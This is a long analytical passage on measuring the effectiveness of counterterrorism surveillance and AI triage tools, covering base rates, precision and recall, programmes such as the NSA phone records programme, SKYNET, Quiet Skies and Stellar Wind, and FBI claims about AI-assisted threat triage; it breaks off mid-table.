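Suppose a country has an average of two attacks a year, which occur independently of one another. The number of attacks in a year then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* attacks is e⁻² × 2ᵏ / *k*!. The chance of no attacks is e⁻², or 13.5 per cent. If an official introduces an AI system in January and it does nothing, there is still about a one in seven chance of no attacks by December. Over a decade at the same rate, the chance of at least one year without attacks is 77 per cent, so officials could probably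 credit the system with a quiet year even if it had no effect.

A year without attacks is still some evidence that the system works. If the system had halved the rate to one attack a year, the chance of a year with none would be 37 per cent, 2.7 times the chance if the rate had stayed at two. A reader who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be 73 per cent confident that the system works. That is a reasonable basis for studying it further, but not for telling Congress that it has stopped attacks.

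Waiting longer helps surprisingly little. Suppose the rate halves, and a researcher has ten years of data from before the change and ten from after it. The typical result would be 20 attacks in the first decade and 10 in the second. If the rate had not changed and 30 attacks had fallen at random into the two decades, a split at least that uneven would occur about 10 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5 per cent before they report an effect. With ten years on each side, a real halving would meet that standard less than half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of meeting it, the researcher would need more than 20 years on each side, during which nothing else that affects terrorism could change.

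It is also very generous to assume that one tool among dozens would halve the rate of attacks. If the tool prevented one attack in ten, lowering the rate from 2 to 1.8 a year, the researcher would need more than 700 years of data on each side. Attacks also come in clusters, because one group often carries out several and others imitate them, so the researcher would need even more data. The airport studies could detect effects because most of them counted incidents worldwide, which ran into the hundreds in a typical year.

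National totals therefore can't show whether a particular tool or programme works, even if officials cite a year without attacks or critics cite an attack that got through. Researchers have to count something that happens more often, such as reports, leads or investigations. Those numbers are large enough to compare, but they don't measure how many attacks were prevented.

### Fifteen reports

When an agency stops a programme, outsiders sometimes see that kind of count for the whole time it ran. The best example is the phone records programme that replaced bulk collection.

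The USA Freedom Act of 2015 replaced bulk collection with a narrower system. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed an order from the surveillance court to get them. To obtain one, it had to persuade the court that it had reason to suspect a particular number. It then received records of that number's contacts and of their contacts, or two hops. The court issued 94 of these orders between 2016 and 2018. They produced about 1.1 billion call records, including duplicates, an average of nearly 12 million per order.

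A Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report, made public in February 2020, described how the NSA used the phone records. Analysts typically turned to the programme after an attack, or when they already knew of a threat. They asked the FBI for the attacker's phone numbers, searched what the NSA already held, obtained a court order if they needed one, mapped the contacts and wrote up the result. They produced one report after a man attacked diners with a machete in Columbus, Ohio, in February 2016, and two after the mass shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando that June. Because these attacks had already happened, the records could only help find accomplices or people planning other attacks. Other reports dealt with suspects, including a possible recruiter for ISIS.

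Over four years, the NSA issued 15 reports that drew on the records. It told the Board that this was extremely low, and that a programme of similar length and cost should have produced thousands or tens of thousands. The benchmark is loose, since the Board's chairman, Adam Klein, put it at hundreds or thousands in his own statement, but 15 falls far short of either figure. In the same period the NSA issued 12,474 reports under Section 702 that concerned an American, more than 800 times as many. Section 702 supplies the content of messages, which gives analysts more to write about, so the comparison shows little beyond which programme produced more reports.

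The FBI later went through the 15 reports to see what they had added.

| What the FBI found | Reports |
|---|---|
| The information was already in its files | 11 |
| It had obtained the same information through other legal process | 2 |
| The information was unique, and the FBI opened an investigation | 1 |
| The information was unique, and the FBI checked one person and took no further action | 1 |

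This is much better evidence than the 12 cases that the agencies chose in 2013, because the Board's staff read 14 of the 15 reports and so saw nearly everything the programme had produced. However, they relied on FBI briefings to sort the reports. Nobody at the NSA or the FBI knew of any comments that readers had made on the reports when they first arrived, so the FBI had to reconstruct afterwards how useful they had been. The Board also warned that each report mixed the phone records with data from other sources, and that a reader could not tell which facts depended on the programme.

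The one investigation is the programme's best result, but its value is hard to judge. The Board published neither its subject nor its outcome. The FBI based its decision to investigate on information one hop from the target and on material from another legal authority. The bureau can get one-hop records with a grand-jury subpoena. The USA Freedom Act's main addition was the second hop, which plays no role in the published account of this case. An agent would still have needed a reason to ask for the number involved, and the NSA's report may have supplied it.

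The New York Times reported that the programme cost $100 million between 2015 and 2019. That is nearly $7 million for each report, and $50 million for each one that gave the FBI new information. This may have been a fair price if the investigation uncovered something serious, but nobody outside government can tell whether it did.

### Why the NSA gave it up

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the records it had collected under the programme since 2015, because phone companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive. Analysts already knew that the data were unreliable and hesitated to depend on them alone. The agency shut the programme down in early 2019. That August Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, told senators that the NSA had weighed the programme's intelligence value against its cost and its compliance and data-quality problems. He nevertheless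 asked Congress to make the legal power permanent, in case it became useful again. Congress let it expire in March 2020.

The NSA's decision to end the programme is unusually credible evidence that its managers didn't think it was worth much. If a terrorist had then carried out an attack that a second hop might have revealed, people would have blamed the NSA for giving up the tool, so its managers had good reason to keep the programme if they valued it highly. The decision also bears on Rachel Brand's 2014 argument, which compared phone records to an insurance policy. The Board's impression was that the NSA had felt obliged to use every power it had, in case the records exposed an unknown plot. Insurance can be worth buying even if the holder never makes a claim, but the NSA weighed the burdens of this programme and ended it. It did so partly because the programme was badly run, so the decision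 is evidence about this programme more than about phone records in general.

Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board disagreed about whether widening the programme beyond telephone records would help. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten doubted that it would. Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze replied, in a joint statement published with the report, that "none of us can know" on the basis of this record. Their objection is reasonable, because the NSA had told the Board that phone records were unlikely to show a suspect's whole social network, since people also communicate in other ways. A programme that covered messaging apps might do better, so the failure of one that didn't is weak evidence about whether a wider one would work. But if nobody can know whether a power would be valuable, its supporters have not yet justified granting it. The two sides were closer than they sounded,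 since LeBlanc and Felten accepted that first-hop records had significant value, and that further hops did too where analysts had a specific reason to want them.

Bamzai and Nitze also compared the programme with its predecessor. The NSA issued 277 reports under bulk collection between 2006 and 2009, or about 90 a year, against about four a year under the new law. Bamzai and Nitze suggested that Congress might have made the programme less useful while making the privacy problem worse. In 2012 analysts searched the bulk database for only about 300 approved terms. In 2018 they ran 164,682 search terms associated with Americans against the NSA's data, though this figure includes email addresses and other terms that could never have matched a phone record.

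This before-and-after comparison is unreliable because the law, the amount of data, the search rules and people's phone use all changed between the two periods. Bamzai and Nitze admitted that they did not know whether technology accounted for most of the fall, and that it was not obvious how to compare the two programmes. The number of reports is also a poor measure of success, and the Board's majority had not been convinced that the old programme was worth keeping, even though it produced more of them.

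### Quiet Skies

The NSA at least had numbers when it made its decision. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which guards American airports, ran its Quiet Skies programme for years without them. The agency applied a set of rules to the travel records of people who were not on any terrorist watchlist. Those who matched received extra screening, and federal air marshals followed some of them onto their flights and took notes on their behaviour. Quiet Skies is one of the nearest precedents for an AI system that scores travellers for risk, since in both cases a computer picks out people whom nobody had suspected. The Boston Globe revealed the programme in 2018.

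In November 2020 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the TSA had not developed performance goals or measures that could show whether Quiet Skies worked, and had not always followed its own guidance. Without such measures, neither the agency nor its critics could tell whether the programme had succeeded or failed.

Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. Her department said the programme cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped any terrorist attacks. She also accused the Biden administration of using it against political opponents and exempting its friends. Tulsi Gabbard, by then the director of national intelligence, had complained in 2024 that air marshals were following her.

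The accusation of favouritism is a reason to end a programme whether or not it works. The claim that Quiet Skies never stopped an attack is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. Suppose someone on no watchlist plots against an American airliner once every ten years on average, and Quiet Skies would catch half of these plotters. Over a decade the expected number of catches is 0.5, so the chance of catching nobody is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. A fairly good programme would therefore catch nobody in ten years more often than not. The cost would still be a serious objection, because at $200 million a year the government would pay an average of $4 billion for each plotter it caught.

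People won't learn much from stopping the programme either, because there are no measures from the years when it was running to compare with later years. The TSA could have collected some cheaply, for example by having air marshals also follow a random sample of unflagged passengers and comparing how often they found somebody of concern in each group. They would probably have found nobody in either. But the agency could also have tested whether its rules picked out travellers whom investigators had come to suspect for other reasons, who are much more numerous than hijackers.

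### The lapse of Section 702

The largest interruption of this kind, on paper, came on 12 June 2026, when Section 702 expired. Bipartisan opposition had defeated attempts to extend the law temporarily, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Officials had described the programme as indispensable, so the expiry should have been an excellent test of that claim.

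However, the collection did not stop. The surveillance court authorises it a year at a time, and the law allows it to continue until the current authorisation runs out, even if the statute has expired (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Companies are still legally required to hand over the messages. The approvals last until March 2027, according to *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), in which the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for renewing the law with a warrant requirement. More than two months after the lapse, Congress had still not renewed the law.

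The group remarked that "the sky has not yet fallen". That is true, but it isn't evidence about the value of Section 702, because the NSA was still using it. For the same reason, an attack in those months would not have shown the harm done by the lapse. Some members of Congress feared that companies would challenge their orders in court and stop supplying messages in the meantime, although people on all sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail in the end. If one large email provider had dropped out for six months while the others continued, the period could have been more informative, because a cleared reviewer could have compared investigations of that provider's users with investigations of similar suspects who used other providers.

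If Congress does nothing before March 2027, Section 702 collection will be interrupted on a date known in advance. The NSA would move some of its targets to individual court orders and others to interception overseas under Executive Order 12333. The interruption would still test the value of Section 702, which is the difference between having it and having the next best alternative. A reviewer could measure how many foreign targets the agency lost, how long it took to recover the rest, and how often a tip reached the FBI later than it would have before.

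The results would still need careful interpretation because the agencies would want the law back. They would have little reason to make the alternatives work well, and they would brief Congress on every missed lead. The best protection is for someone outside the NSA's chain of command to choose the measures and collect the baseline figures before the cut-off, when nobody knows which side each measure will favour. The Board would be well suited to this if it had enough members to act. The NSA's inspector general could do it instead.

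## Hit rates, false alarms and missed attacks

Attacks are too rare to show whether a tool works, but a tool may handle thousands of tips, and an agency can count how many turned out to be real. Officials who defend a tool usually publish only its successes. If an AI system screens 100,000 tips, 20 of which concern real plots, and flags 18 of the 20, the agency can truthfully announce that its AI flagged 18 plots. But a program that flagged 90,000 of the tips at random would also flag about 18 of the 20. Readers can learn very little from the number of successes unless the agency also reports how many harmless tips the system flagged and how many plots it missed.

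### Bayes' rule for tips

Evaluators describe such a tool with four figures. The base rate is the share of real threats among everything the tool examines, here 20 in 100,000, or 0.02 per cent. Recall is the share of real threats that the tool flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real threats.

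If the false alarm rate is 1 per cent, the 100,000 tips divide like this:

| | Real plot | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 1,000 | 1,018 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 98,980 | 98,982 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

Precision is 18 divided by 1,018, or 1.8 per cent. In this example, more than 98 per cent of the flags are false, even though the false alarm rate is 1 per cent.

The general formula comes from the same count. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false alarm rate. Among *N* tips there are *bN* real plots, of which the tool flags *rbN*. There are (1 − *b*)*N* harmless tips, of which it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N*. Dividing the real flags by all the flags cancels *N* and gives Bayes' rule:

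precision = *rb* / [*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

When real threats are rare, the false alarm rate affects precision far more than recall does. Raising recall from 90 to 100 per cent would lift precision only from 1.8 to 2 per cent, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent would lift precision to 15 per cent.

Officials sometimes quote a tool's accuracy instead, meaning the share of all its decisions that were right. This tool is 99 per cent accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be more accurate still, at 99.98 per cent.

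### When 1.8 per cent is good enough

Whether 1.8 per cent is poor depends on what happens to a flagged tip. If an analyst spends two hours on each, the 1,018 flagged tips take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person, and cover 18 of the 20 plots. Spending two hours on every tip would take 100 people a year and find at most two more plots. A flagged tip is 88 times as likely to be real as a tip picked at random, so the tool is worth having if analysts could not otherwise read everything in time.

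A check is worth making if precision exceeds the cost of the check divided by the value of finding a plot. Suppose two hours of an analyst's time cost $200 and the agency values an early discovery at $500,000. Precision then has to exceed 0.04 per cent. The flagged tips are well above that threshold, while tips picked at random are below it. If every flag instead led to a field investigation costing $50,000, precision would have to exceed 10 per cent, which the tool does not achieve. In practice, the analyst's check comes first. An analyst who could dismiss 95 per cent of the false alarms without losing a real plot would pass on 68 tips, 18 of them real, and a full investigation of those would be justified.

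The calculation should also include the effect on the people investigated. Most of the 1,000 harmless tips probably concern innocent people, and an agent visiting their employer would affect them much more than an analyst reading their file for two hours.

The best-known argument against data mining for terrorists leaves out these differences. In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, Bruce Schneier calculated that police would have to investigate 27 million potential plots a day to find about one real one a month. Even if the system raised a false alarm for only one item in a million, police would face 2,750 false alarms a day. His arithmetic is right, but he assumes a system that examines about a trillion items a year in search of ten plots. The base rate in the tips example is 20 million times higher, because somebody was worried enough to send each tip. His argument is therefore strong against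 scanning a whole population but weak against sorting material that people have already singled out.

### SKYNET

The NSA tried to scan something like a whole population. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces leaked agency slides, dated June 2012, about a program that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan's mobile phone records. The analysts had the phones of a few known couriers and wanted to find other people who used phones in similar ways, without following chains of calls. They scored every phone seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million. The 80 features they used included how often the phone travelled, whether it only received calls and how often its owner changed handsets.

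The analysts had seven known courier phones. In each round of the test, they hid one, trained the model to tell the other six from ordinary phones, and checked whether it could find the seventh. The ordinary phones were 100,000 picked at random, which the analysts assumed did not belong to couriers. Their first model compared each phone with the couriers' average profile and did badly. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent when allowed to miss half the couriers. The analysts then added phone numbers from NSA reports that contained the word "courier", keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns, and the rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

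Both rates are small, but they apply to 55 million phones. Nobody outside the agency knows how many real couriers there were, so the precision figures below are based on two guesses of that number.

| Model | False alarm rate | Phones wrongly flagged | Precision with 200 couriers | Precision with 2,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
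| With the extra numbers added | 0.008% | 4,400 | 2% | 19% |

Press coverage mostly used the figure of 99,000, although the slides also report the better model. That model's false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent is uncertain, because it comes from only eight wrongly flagged phones among 100,000, and another random sample could easily have produced four or fifteen. The recall figure is much less certain. Finding half of seven phones means finding three or four, and a model that finds three out of seven in a test could have a true recall of anywhere from 10 to 82 per cent.

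Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reported two criticisms from Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. He said that there were too few known terrorists to train and test the model, and that if the agency used the same records to train and test it, its estimate of the model's performance was worthless. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016), a University of Milan blog post, quotes him calling the method "ridiculously optimistic".

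According to the slides, the analysts left each courier out of the training data before testing the model on that courier, but it is unclear whether they also left out the ordinary phones. A random forest can nearly memorise its training examples, so it would seldom flag a phone that was labelled harmless in training. If the analysts tested the model on those same phones, the false alarm rate among the rest of the 55 million would be higher than the slides suggest, perhaps much higher. The seven couriers were also all linked to al-Qaeda's senior leadership, so the test is weak evidence of how well the model would find couriers who worked for other groups and had other habits.

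The slides contain one other piece of evidence, which favours the model. The NSA already had 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones under surveillance, compared with 0.64 expected by chance. The presenters reasonably took this large improvement as a hopeful sign, while calling their results preliminary. But a phone under surveillance doesn't necessarily belong to a courier. Some of the 21 may also have been among the numbers from the "courier" reports that the analysts had used for training, and the slides don't mention removing those.

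One possible false alarm is Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who probably owned the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide described him as a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, but he has denied being a member of either. A reporter who travels to meet militants moves around much as a courier does, so such a model is especially likely to flag journalists by mistake, and probably aid workers and traders too.

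It is unknown how the NSA used the scores. Some critics linked the program to drone strikes, partly because Michael Hayden, who had led both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Popular Science pointed out that American drones had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, by the count it used. That is far fewer than 99,000, so the government was evidently not treating every match as a target. The slides may also describe an experiment that the agency later improved or dropped. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says the scores were much more likely to be one source of information among several, but that outsiders could not tell how much weight they carried. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist, sued over his alleged place on a target list, and according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* the judge dismissed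 the case after the government invoked state secrets. The NSA did not answer SPYSCAPE's questions about whether it still used the program.

The missing fact is how the scores were used, and it matters more than any of the disputed percentages. A precision of 4 per cent would be respectable if analysts read the files of the top 500 and put 30 of them under closer watch. But if anybody treated a high score as good evidence that a person could lawfully be killed, even 19 per cent would mean that about four out of five of the dead were the wrong people.

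### Learning from a few dozen cases

SKYNET resembles what the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, warned against in 2008. Its report on counterterrorism and privacy distinguished between searches that start from a known suspect and searches for a pattern of behaviour, and concluded that using data mining to identify terrorists automatically was neither feasible nor a sensible goal. The committee behind it included William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. The report was not simply hostile to the technology, and SmartData Collective, a data-industry site, going by press accounts, took it to be mainly a call for oversight and objective evaluation.

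A reader commenting on The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report Data Mining Won't Find the Terrorists* (2008) pointed out that online shops can train their models on millions of purchases, but there have been only dozens of terrorist plots to train on, and the next plotters may not behave like the last ones.

Newer work tries to get round the scarcity of examples. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Disrupt Terrorist Operations*, Lowrance and Pfaff suggest supplementing real examples with artificial ones, and using models that need no labelled examples because they learn what is normal and flag departures from it. Neither method fully solves the problem, because most unusual behaviour is harmless and artificial plots contain only what their designers already believe about plots. As evidence that machine learning works in this field, Lowrance and Pfaff cite a Peruvian study whose model predicted the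 region and the type of a terrorist attack, both correctly 90 per cent of the time. But every record in that study was an attack, so the model never had to pick out an attack from millions of ordinary events, and its results don't show how often it would raise false alarms.

Their main proposal is better. A separate model would watch each source of data, such as bank transfers, travel records or cameras, and a second-level model would look for people or places that several of them had flagged. This can greatly improve precision. If the 1,018 flagged tips went through another screen, also with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false alarm rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first screen's, about 16 real plots and 10 harmless tips would remain. Precision would rise from 1.8 to 62 per cent, but the second screen would miss two more plots.

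The result depends on the mistakes being independent, and they often won't be. A businessman who flies to Peshawar, sends money there and rings numbers there will trip all three alarms for the same innocent reason. If half of the 1,000 false alarms are people like him, precision after the second screen is only about 3 per cent. The design is promising, but Lowrance and Pfaff give no false alarm rates for it.

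Large language models weaken the training objection for written threats. Because they learn from general text, they can recognise a threat to bomb a school without having seen thousands of such threats. Their task is also easier than SKYNET's, because a written threat is much stronger evidence of intent than a travel pattern. However, evaluators still need real cases to measure a model's recall. A model that finds 18 of 20 plots could have a true recall of anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent, and better technology does not narrow that range.

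### Tips from the NSA

Agencies have occasionally counted how many leads proved useful. After the 11 September attacks, President Bush authorised Stellar Wind, an NSA programme to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants and collect phone and internet records in bulk. The NSA sent the FBI phone numbers and email addresses that appeared to be connected with suspected terrorists, and agents investigated them. Bergman, Lichtblau and colleagues reported in *Spy Agency Data After Sept. 11 Led F.B.I. to Dead Ends* (2006) that thousands of these tips produced nothing useful or led to innocent Americans, and that FBI officials repeatedly complained of being swamped.

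Early in 2006 the FBI carried out two studies in which a tip counted as significant if it led agents to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected terrorist, or recruit an informant who could report on terrorists. The first study sampled tips from October 2001 to December 2005 and found that 1.2 per cent were significant. The second looked at every email address the NSA had supplied between August 2004 and January 2006 and found no significant tips. The FBI's lawyers said that its leaders relied partly on the first study when they told Congress that the programme had value.

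The figures come from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), *2009 Joint IG Report on the PSP Annex Vol. III* (2009). The published version hides the number of tips in each study, so outsiders can't tell whether 1.2 per cent means two successes or 200. After The New York Times sued, DOJ OIG announced the release of a partly declassified version of the joint review.

A significant tip was also a fairly modest achievement, since deporting a suspected terrorist falls well short of stopping a plot. The studies most needed a comparison with tips from other sources. If only 0.1 per cent of the FBI's tips from the public met the same standard, the NSA's were 12 times as likely to be significant, but if 5 per cent did, agents were wasting their time on the NSA's.

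The inspector general concluded that Stellar Wind had value in some cases but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Agents who handled the tips said most of them had no connection with terrorism. Several said some tips had led to previously unknown suspects, but none of these agents could name a case. The low yield isn't surprising, because most of the numbers were at best one or two steps removed from a number the NSA suspected. Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, told the inspector general that a low hit rate would not lead him to dismiss a programme's "potency".

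He was right that a low percentage doesn't settle the question, as the 100,000 tips show. But his defence requires somebody to add up the burden of following up the tips, and the FBI had not. Field offices had to carry out at least a threat assessment of each unfamiliar number, which could involve collecting a person's address, employer, foreign travel and relatives' names. They reported the results to headquarters and stored them even when the person had no link to terrorism. The inspector general recommended counting the assessments, recording how many led to an investigation, and checking a representative sample of tips. The government could then have estimated the programme's precision and much of the burden it imposed.

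Secrecy also made the counting harder inside government. The NSA often disguised the origin of its reports, so analysts at other agencies did not know which ones came from Stellar Wind and could not credit or blame it. The CIA had no system for tracking what happened to the reports. When the inspectors general of five agencies asked for successes, officials tended to cite the same handful of cases.

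DOJ OIG also examined the FBI's own use of Section 215 orders from 2007 to 2009, in its third report on the subject. According to New Jersey 101.5's *Watchdog report examines FBI's use of Patriot Act authority*, agents called the orders valuable for developing leads and corroborating other information, but could not name any major case development that came from the records. The office's earlier reviews had found the same, according to a passage quoted by Lawfare. The agents had every reason to mention a success, so their failure to name one is good evidence that there were few. It's weaker evidence that the orders were useless, because interviews can't show how often a record ruled somebody out.

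These findings also bear on the argument that ordinary court orders could have replaced the bulk phone records programme. The orders had little record of success either, but they only had to match a programme that had not stopped an attack, and they exposed far fewer people to surveillance.

### Europe's passenger records

European governments publish something closer to a hit rate. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send the details of each booking to a national unit, which automatically checks them against police databases and preset criteria, such as suspicious routes or payment methods. Staff must review every match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. The European Commission's 2020 review reported that in 2019 the automated checks flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers and the units passed on matches for 0.11 per cent of all passengers.

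Out of a million passengers, the computer flagged 5,900 and staff confirmed 1,100. Using figures for 2018 and 2019, the EU's Court of Justice found that at least five in six matches turned out to be wrong, which means a precision of at most about 17 per cent, ten times that in the tips example. But this comparison makes the system look better than it is. The directive covers terrorism and also much more common serious crimes, such as drug trafficking. Matching a name against a list of wanted people is also easier than predicting who is dangerous. And a confirmed match means only that an official thought the passenger worth passing on, not that the passenger was convicted.

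The figures cannot be used to calculate recall, the share of offenders that the system flagged. A unit that confirmed 1,100 matches could have missed 50 offenders or 5,000, and the only way to find out is to check passengers the system did not flag.

In June 2022 the court upheld the directive in a case brought by the Belgian organisation Ligue des droits humains, but interpreted it narrowly. The court held that because the directive requires criteria that officials have set beforehand, it rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The judges added that because such systems are opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which would make it hard for that person to challenge the decision in court.

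The ruling also helps anyone measuring performance, because a system that keeps adjusting itself after testing is no longer the system that evaluators tested. The first objection does not seem to apply to a model that engineers train once, freeze and review before use, but the second would still apply if nobody can explain the model's matches.

### The attacks that got through

Precision is relatively easy to measure because analysts look at what the tool flagged. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on threats the tool did not flag, most of which stay hidden. After an attack, though, a reviewer can check whether the tool had data about the attacker, whether it flagged him, and whether anybody acted on the flag.

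| Attack | Was there data? | Did the system flag it? | What did people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001, airline prescreening | Yes, from the bookings | Yes, for 10 of the 19 hijackers | Held their checked luggage until they boarded |
| 11 September 2001, FBI files | In part. In July an agent in Phoenix warned of possible terrorists training in aviation | The agent did | Headquarters did not act on the warning before the attacks |
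| Parkland, Florida, school shooting, 2018 | Yes. A caller told the FBI's tip line about the gunman five weeks earlier | No | Staff never sent the tip to the Miami field office |

The first row shows how a system can work as designed and still fail to stop an attack. Lowrance and Pfaff describe how the prescreening program picked out more than half the hijackers. The response was to hold their suitcases until they boarded, which guarded only against someone checking in a bomb and staying off the aeroplane, so it did not stop hijackers who intended to board. This limited response also suited a program with low precision. If the program selected 5 per cent of roughly two million passengers on an ordinary day, it selected 100,000 people, and airports could not have questioned all of them at length.

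*A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (DOJ OIG, 2004) devotes a chapter to the Phoenix warning, a good example of why the three explanations for a missed attack have to stay separate. If there was no data, the remedy is to collect more, or there is no remedy. If the tool had the data and missed the threat, the model needs work. If people ignored the flag, a more sensitive model could make matters worse by producing more flags, because staff who see 55 harmless flags for every real one learn to skim them.

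Hindsight distorts all three answers. Before the 2017 bombing in Manchester, which killed 22 people, neighbours had told police that the bomber, then a youth, voiced support for terrorism and suicide bombing. To judge how police handled those reports, a reviewer would need to know how many similar reports they received about people who never hurt anybody. A fair review of an AI tool would take the score an attacker had on the day before the attack and count how many other people scored at least as high. If there were 50, investigators should probably have visited the attacker, but if there were 40,000, the score would have been almost no help in picking him out.

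Looking only at successful attacks also makes a tool seem worse than it is, because an attack is more likely to succeed if the tool missed it. Suppose that four attacks took place over five years and that informants exposed another 16 plots. A reviewer runs the tool on the records as they stood before each of the 20, and it flags one of the four attackers and 11 of the 16 plots. Its recall is 60 per cent, but a review of the attacks alone would have put it at 25 per cent. The wider review still omits plots that nobody discovered and that came to nothing, but it gives a reasonable estimate from cases that other people found.

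Such a review is possible only if the agency has kept the scores of people it did not flag, the date of each score and the version of the model that produced it. Few agencies have an incentive to store evidence of their own misses, so an overseer would have to require them to keep these records before an attack happens.

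## How much of the credit belongs to the AI

When a tip leads police to someone who was planning an attack, four things have usually gone right. Someone supplied the data, such as a threatening post. An AI system or an ordinary queue brought it to an analyst. The analyst understood it and identified its author. Then an agency decided to send officers. If any step had failed, there would have been no arrest, so an official can truthfully call each one essential.

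The AI system usually replaced something that did the same job less well, so its contribution is the difference between the two. Suppose half of all plotters leave a trace that reaches the FBI, the AI brings that trace to an analyst in time 90 per cent of the time, and the people involved then act correctly 80 per cent of the time. The bureau would then stop 36 per cent of plots. If the queue that the AI replaced would have brought up the trace in time 80 per cent of the time, the bureau would have stopped 32 per cent without the AI. The AI played a part in stopping all of the 36 per cent, but the bureau would have stopped eight out of nine of those plots without it.

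An AI system can also work as intended without preventing an attack. Riedman (2026), who studies school shootings, describes the case of a teenager who attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Months earlier, an automatic system at OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT about mass violence. Employees who read them recommended contacting the police, but managers only deleted the account. The failure was in that decision, not in the data, the software or the analysts' work.

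### The North Carolina preschool

On the May 2026 podcast, Patel said that the FBI had stopped a school massacre in North Carolina because it received a tip and "we were able to triage it with artificial intelligence", according to the Washington Examiner. He didn't name the case. In an op-ed for Fox News a few days later, Patel wrote of an "attacker plotting a mass shooting" at a preschool, very probably Zachary Newell, a 25-year-old from Newport.

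Newell posted threats on YouTube on 26 and 27 August 2025, including one to shoot 20 black children at a preschool. Google reported them to the FBI's National Threat Operations Center on 31 August, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Carteret County Man Arrested After Threatening to “Shoot Up” Black Children* (2025). Google had linked the account to Newell's email address and to phone numbers and a street address. FOX 35 Orlando's *Man who allegedly vowed to 'shoot up' preschoolers caught by FBI* (2025) reported that sheriff's deputies confronted him at home the same day and that he allegedly admitted writing the comment. Federal agents took him into custody on 1 September.

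Google therefore supplied both the tip and most of the information that identified him. According to Patel's op-ed, the FBI's software transcribes calls, drafts a summary of each threat, searches for related tips and gives every tip a "lead value" so that the most serious come up first. Google presumably sent its report in writing, so the transcription probably didn't matter. An examiner would have seen at once that an explicit threat to shoot children was urgent, so the software could have helped mainly by getting somebody to read it sooner.

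Google's report came four days after the last of the threats, and the visit came less than a day after the report. If the score saved as much as ten hours, deputies would still have reached Newell by the next day without it. The delay would have mattered only if he was about to act, and the public record contains little sign that he was. The sheriff's office said he had not mentioned a specific preschool, and neither federal announcement mentions a weapon. He pleaded guilty to communicating threats and received two years in prison. In the sentencing announcement, *Newport Man Sentenced to 2 Years* (2026), the US attorney credited the FBI's quick response with "preventing a shooting". He did not mention AI, and neither did Patel when he praised the arrest in September 2025.

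To give the AI credit, a reviewer would need to know when Google's report arrived, what score it received, how many tips were ahead of it and when an examiner opened it. All of that should be in the FBI's logs, and releasing it for one closed case would reveal very little about how the model works.

### The Queens high school

Patel's second example was a school shooting in New York that he said the FBI stopped because of a tip from "private-sector partners who are building out AI infrastructure". Taken literally, his words mean only that the tip came from companies that build AI. The Washington Examiner's article quoted them but made the stronger claim that AI systems had analysed the tip.

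The case very probably involves a 16-year-old at Benjamin Cardozo High School in Queens. At 10:17 a.m. on 18 September 2025, he allegedly posted a picture of his classwork on Instagram with a message that he was about to "shoot the school up". The FBI learned of it at about 11:33 and police responded at 11:45, according to FOX 5 New York's *Teen arrested at Benjamin Cardozo High School after posting threat on Instagram*. The FBI gave police his name, location and a phone number. Officers found him, called the number and heard his phone ring. In his backpack they found a pistol loaded with 13 rounds.

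Official accounts differ about who sent the tip. According to the Queens District Attorney's *Cardozo High School Student Charged with Gun Possession and Making Terroristic Threat*, the charges state that Instagram's owner, Meta, notified the FBI. In an Associated Press report carried by the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), the police commissioner said that a person who saw the post had alerted the bureau. *FBI tip leads NYPD to 16-year-old arrested with loaded gun inside school* (Bussey, 2025) attributed the alert to Instagram's moderators. All three could be right if a user complained to Instagram and a moderator passed the complaint on. If Meta's software found the post, AI deserves much of the credit, but the FBI's own AI does not.

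The FBI knew nothing for the first 76 of the 88 minutes between the post and the police response. Identifying the student and getting officers moving then took about 12 minutes. That time is equally consistent with AI having put the tip at the top of a long queue, the queue having been short that morning, or Meta having a direct line for threats to life. That day, Patel credited a quick response by police and FBI personnel, according to NDTV (2025).

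This is a stronger case of prevention than the North Carolina one, because the student had a loaded gun inside the school he was allegedly threatening. Nobody can be sure he would have fired it, but delay would have been dangerous. Faster sorting, if it happened, could therefore have helped a lot.

| Case | Data | AI | Analyst | Decision |
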